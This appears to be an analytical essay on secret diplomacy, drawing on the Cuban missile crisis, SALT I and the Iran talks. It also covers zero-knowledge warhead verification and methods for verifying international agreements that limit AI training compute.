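Secrecy inside a government can also affect how far its rival trusts it. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, ask whether a state can reassure a rival simply by appearing friendly. A hostile state can pretend to be friendly, but it must then hide its plans, and officials who cannot consult one another freely will carry out those plans less well.

In the model, the first state decides whether to exploit its rival and, if so, how much secrecy to use. More secrecy makes discovery less likely but reduces what the plan can achieve. The rival sees either the plan or only friendly behavior, then decides whether to accommodate the first state or contain it, though containment harms both states.

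Suppose a successful plan is worth 1 without secrecy, 0.5 with half secrecy and 0 with total secrecy. Half secrecy is then the best choice for a state that would face containment if caught, according to the formulas in Yoder and Spaniel's appendix. Such a plan stays hidden with probability 0.5(1 − *t*), where *t* is transparency. Suppose also that exploiting the rival lowers the first state's payoff by an amount that only it knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while accepting the status quo lowers it by 0.2. Containment lowers the rival's payoff by 0.3.

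**How transparency affects secret exploitation**

| | Transparency of 20% | Transparency of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first state exploits its rival | 40% | 25% |
| Chance that its plan stays hidden | 40% | 10% |
| Rival's estimate that it is being exploited, after seeing only friendly behavior | 21% | 3% |

Transparency discourages secret plans and makes friendly behavior better evidence of friendly aims. But a small increase in transparency can help some hostile states. When a government is very opaque, its rival contains it no matter how friendly it seems, so it gains nothing by hiding a hostile plan. If the government is slightly more transparent, the rival sometimes accommodates it, which a hostile state can exploit. With further increases, the plan becomes too likely to be discovered to be worth pursuing.

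Yoder and Spaniel's case study is the July Crisis of 1914. Germany secretly promised to support Austria-Hungary on July 5 and 6, while the Kaiser left on his usual summer cruise as if nothing were wrong. Friendly appearances can mislead even when they are real evidence. Even in the more transparent example, the rival puts the chance of exploitation at 3%.

The model concerns plans that one state hides from its rival, but in a back channel the rival knows the secret. Still, a government that can hide talks from its own ministries could probably hide hostile plans in the same way, so its friendly behavior should reassure the rival less. Keeping talks within a small circle may also lead to worse agreements, because the negotiators cannot consult all the experts they need.

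### Do rivals believe private words?

Part of the dispute is about facts. Fearon's argument implies that a private threat should barely change a rival's estimate of the sender's resolve. Trager expects it to change the estimate when the threat could provoke a harmful response. Kurizaki argues that privacy makes it easier to give way, which does not require the estimate to change. In Trager's summary of Kurizaki's argument, a private threat need not raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the sender will act, but it does not reduce that estimate to zero either. Evidence that private threats rarely change rivals' estimates would therefore count against Trager but not against Kurizaki.

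Survey experiments, such as *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), test how ordinary Americans judge public and private threats. But the recipients of private threats are officials, who may know the sender well and have intelligence to check its words against. Records of what officials thought at the time are better evidence. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a study of documents from the Berlin crisis, which found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones.

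Such records are limited. The political scientists Gill and Spirling observe that researchers cannot even say which topics diplomats discuss privately and which in public.

### Do secret deals last?

The commentary *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* argues that secret alliances deter enemies less well than open ones and are likely to end sooner. The allies cannot station troops on each other's territory without revealing the alliance, so they have fewer ways to reassure each other. Secret deals between rivals may differ, since rivals seldom want foreign troops on their territory, but the rivals also lack many visible ways to show commitment.

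The collapse of the Oslo Accords is weak evidence that secret deals fail. The negotiators met in secret, but the agreement was public, so its collapse is better evidence about the effects of surprising divided societies with a deal than about the effects of hiding its terms. To learn whether hidden terms last, researchers would need to compare them with published terms on similar matters.

Historians would also have to allow for the secret deals they don't know about. Suppose half of all secret deals last, and historians eventually learn of 80% of those that fail but only 40% of those that last. Then two-thirds of the deals they know about will have failed. The bias could also run the other way if governments declassify their successes sooner than their failures.

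## Have secret channels worked? Evidence from crises and arms control

Governments rarely publish what a rival has told them in private, so the best evidence on secret channels comes from archives that opened decades later. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses such archives to compare how Soviet actions, private statements and public statements affected American officials during the Berlin Crisis. The crisis began in November 1958, when Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. It lasted until 1963 and included the building of the Berlin Wall and a standoff between American and Soviet tanks.

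### What moved the White House over Berlin

Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents. According to an April 2018 draft of their article, they used State Department cables recording what Soviet officials had told American diplomats for private statements, the CIA's translations of broadcasts and press releases for public statements, and internal White House papers for American reactions. They also searched the *New York Times* for hostile acts and found 91, of which 81 involved detaining or halting military convoys and transports.

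Katagiri and Min split the documents into passages of about 300 words and labeled roughly 1,900 of them by hand, according to whether they showed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on the words in these passages and used it to label the other 35,000. They could then test whether the White House expressed more concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile acts.

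**Estimated long-run effect of one more hostile signal**

| Signal | Rise in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile act | 12–15% |
| Private threat by a senior official | 5–8% |
| Public threat by a senior official | 2–3% |

Actions mattered most, and private words mattered more than public ones, but all the effects were small. In an average week, which produced about 2.5 such White House documents, it took between five and eight extra private threats by senior officials to add one more. The estimate for public threats is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than the estimate for private threats. The gap between private and public words is somewhat clearer when the analysis includes statements by lower-ranking officials and the Soviet media.

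Katagiri and Min attribute the ranking to noise. Officials were busy, and only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A convoy stuck at a checkpoint got their attention more easily than another speech did. Public statements also addressed several audiences, and their tone varied more than that of private statements.

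Suppose a government that intends to act makes a private threat in 60% of weeks, and one that does not intend to act makes one in 20%. If a rival initially sees a 50% chance that the government intends to act, a private threat should raise that estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If leaders also make public threats to please voters, the figures for public threats might be 90% and 70%, and a public threat would raise the estimate only to 56%.

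Rival states can misread each other's actions for the same reason. In October 1973 the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve during the Arab–Israeli war. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The Berlin results are evidence against the view that private threats convey nothing, but they have weaknesses. American diplomats cabled Washington only the conversations they thought worth reporting, while the CIA's service recorded public statements in bulk. Private statements may therefore seem clearer partly because diplomats had selected them. Something else, such as an approaching summit, could also have caused both the threats and the concern, although the results largely held when Katagiri and Min compared White House documents with the previous week's signals.

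All the archives were American, so they show how Soviet statements affected Washington but not the reverse. The study also measured threats, so the Berlin figures don't show whether officials believe private promises, which a secret bargain depends on.

### Why a survey gives a different answer

In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, 1,203 US citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in hypothetical crises whose details varied at random. Public and private threats both made people think the country was more likely to stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. The effect of public threats also depended on the threatening country's domestic politics, which suggests that people were thinking about audience costs.

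The difference may not be mainly due to officials knowing more than the public. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* cites an earlier study of how people judge resolve, in which results from an American public sample largely held for members of the Israeli parliament.

The two kinds of research also address different questions. Survey respondents read one clear threat with their full attention, whereas White House staff had to find the threats among thousands of other statements. A public threat may be slightly more convincing than the same threat made in private, even if most public statements are less informative than most private ones.

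Leaders may also avoid the kind of threat that surveys describe. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945, partly, they argue, because leaders think it unwise to commit themselves so clearly. But studying past crises may understate the power of public threats. If a rival expects a leader to suffer heavily for backing down, it may concede before a crisis begins, leaving no crisis to study.

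### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 27, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove them if the Americans removed their Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy told him that the president was willing to remove the Jupiters but needed four to five months and could say nothing about it in public. He said that announcing the decision immediately would tear NATO apart. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

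Khrushchev then tried to get the promise in writing. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on October 30 but returned Khrushchev's letter about it. Kennedy feared that such a letter might surface and ruin his political career. The Soviet Union had only an oral promise, but the United States kept it and removed the last Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963.

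Secrecy let President Kennedy make the trade without his allies seeing him give up their missiles under threat. But the trade may not have ended the crisis. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev had told his colleagues he was ready to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached them. The promise was also unusually easy to keep, because the Jupiters were obsolete and American submarines could replace them.

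Private messages had not always been reliable, even that month. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who had often carried messages between the two leaders, had assured Robert Kennedy that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023) nonetheless finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev each thought the other's private messages were closer to the truth than his public ones, though both men struggled to make themselves believed in public or in private.

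Only a handful of American officials knew about the promise, and they did not tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Congress, Turkey or the rest of NATO. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, mentioned that the Jupiters would be withdrawn but denied any bargain. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted that he had cut the evidence of one. The National Security Archive later printed the edited account beside Dobrynin's cable, which had first appeared in English in 1994.

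For 27 years, most Americans believed that Kennedy had won by standing firm. In the popular version, he cleverly ignored Khrushchev's public demand about Turkey and accepted a softer private letter from the day before. According to History News Network, recordings of the White House meetings prove that this story is a myth meant to conceal the trade. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the secrecy had misled colleagues, allies and later officials into thinking that firmness had been enough.

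The secrecy also hurt Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who had been right to suggest trading the missiles in Turkey. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official who accused him of having "wanted a Munich". Khrushchev could not tell his own public what he had won, so he looked as if he had simply retreated. His colleagues removed him two years later, although they had many other complaints.

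Some historians think the false lesson encouraged Johnson to expect that military pressure would work in Vietnam. This is plausible but hard to prove, because he had other reasons to escalate.

### Two sets of negotiators in SALT I

The talks that led to SALT I opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. The two sides soon disagreed about what to limit. The Soviet Union wanted to begin with missile defenses alone, while the United States wanted to limit offensive missiles as well.

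In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took up the problem with Dobrynin in Washington. Neither Smith nor the secretary of state, William Rogers, knew about this until May 19, when they learned of the bargain. The next day the two governments announced that they would work out a treaty on missile defenses together with some limits on offensive weapons.

The announcement broke the deadlock and prepared the way for the agreements of May 1972. Kissinger defended the secrecy in his memoirs, complaining that the government's agencies fought one another and leaked. But the official delegations might have reached a similar compromise. In early May 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised a related idea with Smith, who did not know that Kissinger was discussing the same subject. During those months, Soviet leaders knew more about American policy than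 the American delegation did. They could also try a proposal in one channel and compare the answer with what they heard in the other.

Critics blame the back channel for a mistake about submarine-launched missiles. Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether the freeze on offensive missiles should include them, and Kissinger replied that the United States could accept it either way, although Smith's delegation had been trying to include them. Leaving them out would have favored the Soviet Union, which was building missile submarines quickly while the United States was building none.

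American officials spent much of the following year trying to bring submarines back into the negotiations. In April 1972 Kissinger went to Moscow in secret, and the American ambassador there learned of the visit only near its end. Kissinger returned with a Soviet proposal for a limit of 62 modern submarines and 950 missiles. Raymond Garthoff, who served on Smith's delegation, later argued that this limit was so high that it barely restrained Soviet plans.

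An expert accompanying Kissinger would probably have warned him against his first answer. Even so, the delegation might not have obtained a much lower limit, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons to protect a program in which they were catching up.

Framel recounts that on May 29, 1972, Nixon advised the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to rely on what Nixon said through the private channel, "not what anyone else tells him". During the same visit, Nixon privately assured Brezhnev that the United States would not use its right to replace 54 old land-based missiles with new ones on submarines. Congress approved the offensive limits that year without knowing of this assurance, which it learned about only in June 1974. By then, Senator Henry Jackson and other critics suspected Kissinger of hiding concessions, and the news strengthened their case against further arms control.

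### Oman and the Iranian nuclear talks

The evidence is weaker for the American talks with Iran in Oman than for the two Cold War cases. Most official records of the talks are still closed, and the main account is *The Back Channel*, a 2019 memoir by William Burns, who was deputy secretary of state during the talks.

In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, met Iranian officials in Muscat, Oman, but made little progress. Burns led a larger team there in March 2013 and indicated that the United States might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits. This was the concession Iran most wanted, and it would have been very hard to offer publicly because Israel and many members of Congress insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all.

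Iranians elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, that June, and the secret talks moved much faster in the fall. By early November the two sides had a nearly complete draft. They took it to the official negotiations in Geneva, which also included Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia. On November 24 all seven countries announced an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and gave inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants, in exchange for about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

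The draft saved a lot of time, since the official talks had been stuck for years. But Rouhani's election seems at least as important as the secrecy. The first two meetings in Oman were just as secret as the later ones and produced no agreement, though they gave both governments a channel that was ready when Iran's politics changed.

President Barack Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel on September 30, 2013, more than a year after the first meeting. The other governments in the official talks heard about it over the next several weeks. The American public learned of it from press reports on the day of the agreement. In February 2013 a State Department spokeswoman had denied that the two governments were holding direct talks.

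France joined the Geneva talks expecting to negotiate, but received a text that the United States and Iran had almost finished. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly criticized the draft, particularly its treatment of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The round ended on November 10, 2013, without a deal, and negotiators tightened the terms before they met again. Netanyahu called the resulting agreement a "historic mistake", and Saudi officials complained that Washington had deceived them.

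Israel and Saudi Arabia would have disliked the terms however the Americans had negotiated them. Although the French objection caused a delay of only two weeks, it is better evidence of the harm secrecy did, because France supported a deal and had useful changes to propose.

### The talks nobody hears about

These three channels are famous partly because they led to agreements. Participants write memoirs about their successes, and historians look for the origins of important treaties. When secret talks fail, both governments may prefer not to disclose them. A leader who made a generous offer and was refused has particular reason to keep quiet.

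Suppose rivals open 100 secret channels and 30 of them lead to a deal. If historians learn of 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures, they will know of 27 successes and 21 failures. Secret channels will seem to work 56% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Among deals already reached, the bias may be reversed, with historians more likely to learn of those that collapsed.

Some failures do become known. Framel mentions the secret peace negotiations of 1916, which did not end the First World War. Historians know about Bolshakov's false assurances because the crisis that followed was so important, whereas a similar deception in a quieter year might have been recorded only in the archives.

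Researchers could reduce the bias by using a government's full archives to count every secret channel it opened in a chosen period, including those that failed. They would also need to compare the disputes in which leaders used these channels with similar disputes in which leaders talked only in the open. That comparison is difficult because leaders do not choose secrecy at random. They may choose it when open talks look hopeless, which would make secret channels seem less effective than they are, or when they already have signs that the rival will agree, which would make the channels seem more effective.

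### When to go public

In Cuba, SALT I and Oman, secrecy caused the least trouble while leaders were finding out whether a deal was possible. It caused more when a few people settled technical details alone, when allies received a finished text, and when governments kept hiding a bargain after carrying it out. These cases cannot show how often secret channels succeed.

Mikhail Troitskiy argues in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War* that half-secret talks have their own difficulties. In 2025 the United States was openly mediating between Russia and Ukraine, but outsiders could not see what each side had offered. Russia reportedly suggested giving up parts of occupied southern Ukraine in return for parts of the Donbas region that it did not hold. Ukraine and its European partners showed interest, and Russia then withdrew the offer, which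 it could do with little political damage because it had never made the offer in public.

Troitskiy recommends starting talks in secret and then publishing something that would be awkward to take back, such as a guiding principle, a set of matching steps or a temporary ceasefire. He thinks Washington's more successful mediation efforts that year stayed confidential until concrete steps were ready and then quickly became public. His sample has the same bias as any other list of known successes. He also admits that Russia was stronger than the other parties Washington had recently pushed toward de-escalation.

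The SALT announcement of May 1971 is the best example of his advice. It committed both governments to a principle a year before they signed the agreements but left the numbers open. The mistake was keeping the delegation out until then. Experts who can keep a secret should join before anyone discusses which weapons to count, even if the public hears nothing for months.

Allies need to know early enough to change the terms. In the Iranian case, the United States could have briefed France after Iran had accepted the idea of limited enrichment but before American and Iranian negotiators wrote most of the text. This would have increased the risk of a leak, but the risk was probably worth taking because the official talks could not produce an agreement without France. The case for briefing Israel as early is weaker, since its government opposed any enrichment and had a strong reason to expose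 the talks.

Legislators should see all the terms before they vote, including private assurances like the one Nixon gave Brezhnev. Individual messages, such as warnings sent through the US–China AI incident channel, can stay confidential longer.

A promise that one government can carry out alone within a few months, such as removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, can stay secret until it is fulfilled. Once the missiles were gone, there was much less reason for secrecy. Kennedy's advisers might still have worried about NATO for a few years, but that does not explain a silence that lasted until 1989.

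## Can a state prove compliance without giving away its secrets?

Each government in an arms agreement will want to check that the other is keeping it. This is hardest when inspectors must examine something secret. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the treaty did not limit warheads in storage. If a future treaty required the United States and Russia to dismantle stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each container held a real warhead rather than a dummy, without learning how the warhead was built. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

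Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two ways to recognize a warhead. Inspectors can look for agreed attributes, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or they can compare the item with a warhead they already trust, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. Comparison is harder to fool, since a host might assemble a lump of plutonium that has every agreed attribute but is not a bomb. The raw measurements would reveal secrets with either method.

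### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that takes measurements, analyzes them out of sight and displays only "yes" or "no". American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, using it to confirm six attributes of plutonium. Russian scientists demonstrated their own version to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009, and a Chinese weapons institute completed a similar system in 2011.

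The inspectors fear that the host has rigged such a device to accept a dummy, and the host fears that the inspectors have hidden a recorder inside. Even after taking the device apart, neither side can be sure that a modern chip does only what it should, because the chip may have millions of components about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler.

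### A measurement with nothing to hide

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In their protocol, inspectors see the result of the measurement, but it contains no secret if the host is honest.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) introduces the idea with a puzzle. Peggy has two cups with the same number of marbles in each, and wants to convince Victor of this without telling him the number. If each cup holds 40, she secretly fills two bags with 60 marbles each, and Victor decides which bag to empty into which cup. He then counts 100 marbles in each cup. He already knew he would find 100 if Peggy was honest, so he learns only that the cups match.

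For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host fires a beam of neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side record those that get through. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and they have no electronics that could be rigged. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. It runs roughly as follows.

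1. The inspectors choose a trusted warhead from a deployed missile. The host puts this warhead and the item it wants to have accepted into sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would register with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspectors announce which way the containers should face and where they want detectors.
4. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. Where it expects 400, it secretly preloads a pair of detectors with 600 bubbles each.
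5. The inspectors choose which detector in each pair to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the other item.
6. The host turns on the beam, and the inspectors count the bubbles afterwards.

If both objects are genuine, every detector ends with about 1,000 bubbles. A dense part of the warhead stops more neutrons, but the detector behind it started with more bubbles, so its final count is about the same as the others.

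The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector every time, repeated totals would vary with a standard deviation of 20, the square root of 400, and the inspectors could work out that the exposure had added 400. The host therefore lets the preload vary at random, as a real exposure would. The standard deviation of the totals is then about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever is in the container.

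Suppose the host presents a dummy that lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles instead of 400. If the host preloads both detectors with 600, the one behind the dummy will show 1,100. It does better to preload one with 600 and the other with 500, and hope that the inspectors put the one with 500 behind the dummy. They will do so half the time. Otherwise the totals are 900 and 1,100, and the inspectors know that something is wrong. The chance of escaping detection in five independent rounds is one half to the fifth power, or about 3%.

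That assumes the inspectors always notice a mismatch. If they miss one in ten, a cheating host goes undetected 55% of the time in a single round and about 5% of the time over five rounds. A host that fails also exposes part of its preload, so its secrets are safe only if it follows the rules.

### Steel and aluminum cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on stacks of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes hidden under an aluminum hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures of each stack, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

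When the hidden stack matched the reference, the totals varied only as much as chance would predict. The researchers then tried four fakes. They easily detected a stack with its left and right sides swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The hardest to detect had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one. Chance alone would produce a deviation as large as the one they saw about 1.3% of the time. For differences that small, they recommended a stricter test or repeated measurements.

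The experiment used one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. A view from one angle can miss a change that leaves the amount of metal along the beam the same, so the full procedure lets inspectors ask for other orientations.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated a cheating host's chance of escaping detection when inspectors check nine items at once against one trusted warhead. If all nine are fakes, the host avoids a mismatch only if the inspectors happen to match one particular preload to the trusted warhead, which has a one in ten chance. Because the inspectors also have a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host goes undetected in 19% of rounds. Checking many warheads together is therefore more efficient than checking them in pairs.

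### Problems with a real warhead

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in 2015. Their paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, points out that the test shows only that the objects are the same, so they could all be empty containers. The inspectors must therefore be sure that the reference warhead is real, and someone must guard it between inspections so that nobody can replace it. This seems a more serious weakness than the chance of a cheat passing a single round, since repeating the test will never expose a false reference.

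Repetition is also slow. A computer can exchange thousands of messages in seconds, but each measurement of a warhead might take from tens of minutes to several hours.

Accidents can leak secrets even if the host is honest. If someone places a warhead slightly off its mark, the outlines of its parts will show up as bands of high and low counts. If the beam fails to turn on, the inspectors will see the whole preload and can use it to work out the picture the host was hiding. Misalignments too small to notice in one test might become visible after many.

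Glaser and Goldston suggest a precaution that should prevent an accidental leak. Someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped while the host examines the detectors in private. If the host finds no secrets, it releases the detectors, and the inspectors compare them with the developed film to check that the host has not altered them. However, a host that refuses to release the detectors will look as if it has cheated.

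The Sandia group also notes that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part. A list of totals near 1,000 would prove little to a third country, because the host and the inspectors could have invented it together. That is a drawback if the treaty relies on other states to punish violations.

### Later tests

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hide the measurement in another way. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so neutrons that pass through a warhead reveal what it contains. The MIT group adds a secret thickness of similar material to the beam's path, and the inspectors see only the combined effect. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment in which the method showed whether two objects matched. Inspectors could still calculate an upper limit on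 the material in the warhead, but an extra 1–2 kilograms of plutonium in the beam would make that limit too high to be useful.

Kowitt and colleagues have since replaced this system's digital equipment with a circuit of about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to check by X-ray or by taking it apart. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, which correspond to particular energies. They tested it on highly enriched uranium and a depleted-uranium fake. The inspectors' figure was the ratio of neutrons counted at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs to those counted at an energy it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

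The result is clear, but the test was easy because the two materials were at opposite extremes. The researchers have not yet tried plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Their neutron source's output also varied by more than 15% in a single day, and the six-sigma result comes from the two days without this problem.

The inspectors could reassure the host about the equipment by supplying ten copies and letting the host choose eight to dismantle. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that both would escape dismantling would be about 2.2%. But a single rigged copy would escape 20% of the time, so a host that feared one hidden recorder would want more copies or a chance to examine the last two afterwards.

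Sandia researchers object that the bubble detectors and the MIT system both contain secret information, so the inspectors can never examine the equipment freely. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes two instruments that avoid this problem. The host places two items on opposite sides of a detector surrounded by a rotating mask. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so whenever the mask blocks part of one item, it uncovers the same part of the other. If the items are identical, the radiation reaching the detector stays constant as the mask turns. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a procedure in which the inspectors learn only whether a count has gone above or below agreed limits.

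In August 2025 the team took both instruments to the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. They measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which contained a warhead's nuclear components but no explosives. They showed that the instruments could use neutrons and gamma rays to confirm a matching pair and reject a mismatched one. If no identical pair was available, they planned to measure the same object twice for the matching case. Marleau warns that, over many measurements, small fluctuations as the edges of the mask pass the detector might reveal design details.

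The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports on a zero-knowledge scheme from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that uses AI to judge the measurements. At the time, the scheme had overcome only its first obstacle.

The Pantex measurements are the best evidence so far that a confidential warhead check can work, because the objects measured were close to real warheads. The remaining problem is largely custody, since somebody has to vouch for the reference warhead and watch over it.

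### What an AI agreement might limit

An AI agreement would have to limit an activity as well as objects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. By comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its R1 model.

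The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, sixteen would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so no single unmonitored site could finish a banned run quickly. But sixteen chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 18 days, and 60 sites of that size could complete a banned run in about a month if they shared the work without losing speed.

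Better algorithms also produce stronger models from the same amount of computing, so the draft restricts some research as well. Inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions.

Other agreements could be less drastic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test, before releasing a model widely, whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Checking either kind of rule means finding out what a rival's chips have been used for, but the rival will want to protect its models, data and code, which an inspector could steal and use.

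### How to check a training run in confidence

One method resembles the warhead check, because the host has to commit itself before it knows what the inspectors will choose.

1. During training, the host regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and code it will use to produce the next copy.
2. The host gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. This seals the record.
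3. The inspectors pick segments of the run at random.
4. A small group of computers that both sides have vetted and guard starts from one saved copy, repeats the segment and compares the result with the next copy. The inspectors learn whether the two match and how many operations the segment took.

If 5% of the segments are false, each random check has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 60 checks all miss is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%, so the inspectors will find at least one false segment about 95% of the time, whether the record has ten thousand segments or a million.

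But a serious violation might occupy far less than 5% of the record. A data center with 100,000 chips working at the rate above would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be only 0.08% of that. Sixty checks would find it less than 5% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 3,800 checks for a 95% chance. So random checks are much better at exposing a largely false record than at finding one small banned run in an otherwise accurate one.

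A host might also write code or data that passes the repetition test while concealing what the run was for. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Even honest repetitions can differ slightly, so inspectors must either control the causes of those differences or accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

Inspectors also need to know that the record is complete. In compute accounting, they work out how much the chips could have done and subtract the work they have verified. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the inspectors verify jobs that used 6.9 million. The remaining 300,000 are too few for a banned run, which would need about 700,000. But if the inspectors can estimate the chips' efficiency only to within 10%, as many as 720,000 chip-hours could be missing, enough for the whole run. Better power meters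 would help only if researchers could also work out how much power a truthfully reported job should use.

Some rules can be enforced without access to code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Answering users' questions requires sending only text, whereas training a model across many groups requires constantly exchanging large updates. A narrow connection would let the chips answer questions but make training across groups very slow, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's model.

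If the rule concerns how a model behaves, inspectors must be able to test the model without copying it. A secure area within a chip can run a test that both sides have approved while keeping the model and the test questions private. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined government. They also note that the science of testing models is young, so even a perfectly confidential test might not measure the right thing.

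### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

They think the methods that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but cannot say how much, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people knew and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. With ten people, the chance would be 18%. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective.

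Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. They would follow the chips rather than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and their supply chain is fairly easy to watch. A government could still hide chips it acquired before the counting began.

The technical methods will take longer. Baker and colleagues expect all three technical layers to be "circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip, watches its memory and controls which other chips it can contact. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to chips already in use.

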